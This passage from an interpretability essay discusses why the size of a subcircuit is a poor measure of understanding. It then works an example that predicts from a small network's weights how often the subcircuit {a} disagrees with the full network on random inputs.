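Many useful explanations would fail this standard. For example, it helps to know that a neuron tracks the largest number so far, even if that doesn't predict the error rate. Still, the result is a reason for caution about using size as a measure of understanding. Removing almost any neuron from the 432-parameter network badly damages its accuracy, so searching for a smaller subcircuit would help little. We may be unable to understand 16 neurons that constantly affect one another, even though one explanation may be enough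 for a hundred that all do the same job.

We can test our understanding of a subcircuit by predicting something from its weights and then measuring it. Suppose x1 and x2 are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The neurons c and d still cancel and e is still 0, so the full network outputs 1 when x1 + x2 is above 1.25. With removed neurons set to 0, {a} outputs 1 when the sum is above 1.5. The two disagree in the strip between those lines, whose area is 0.75²/2 - 0.5²/2, or about 0.156. So {a} should differ from the network on about 15.6% of random inputs, which a few thousand runs would confirm.
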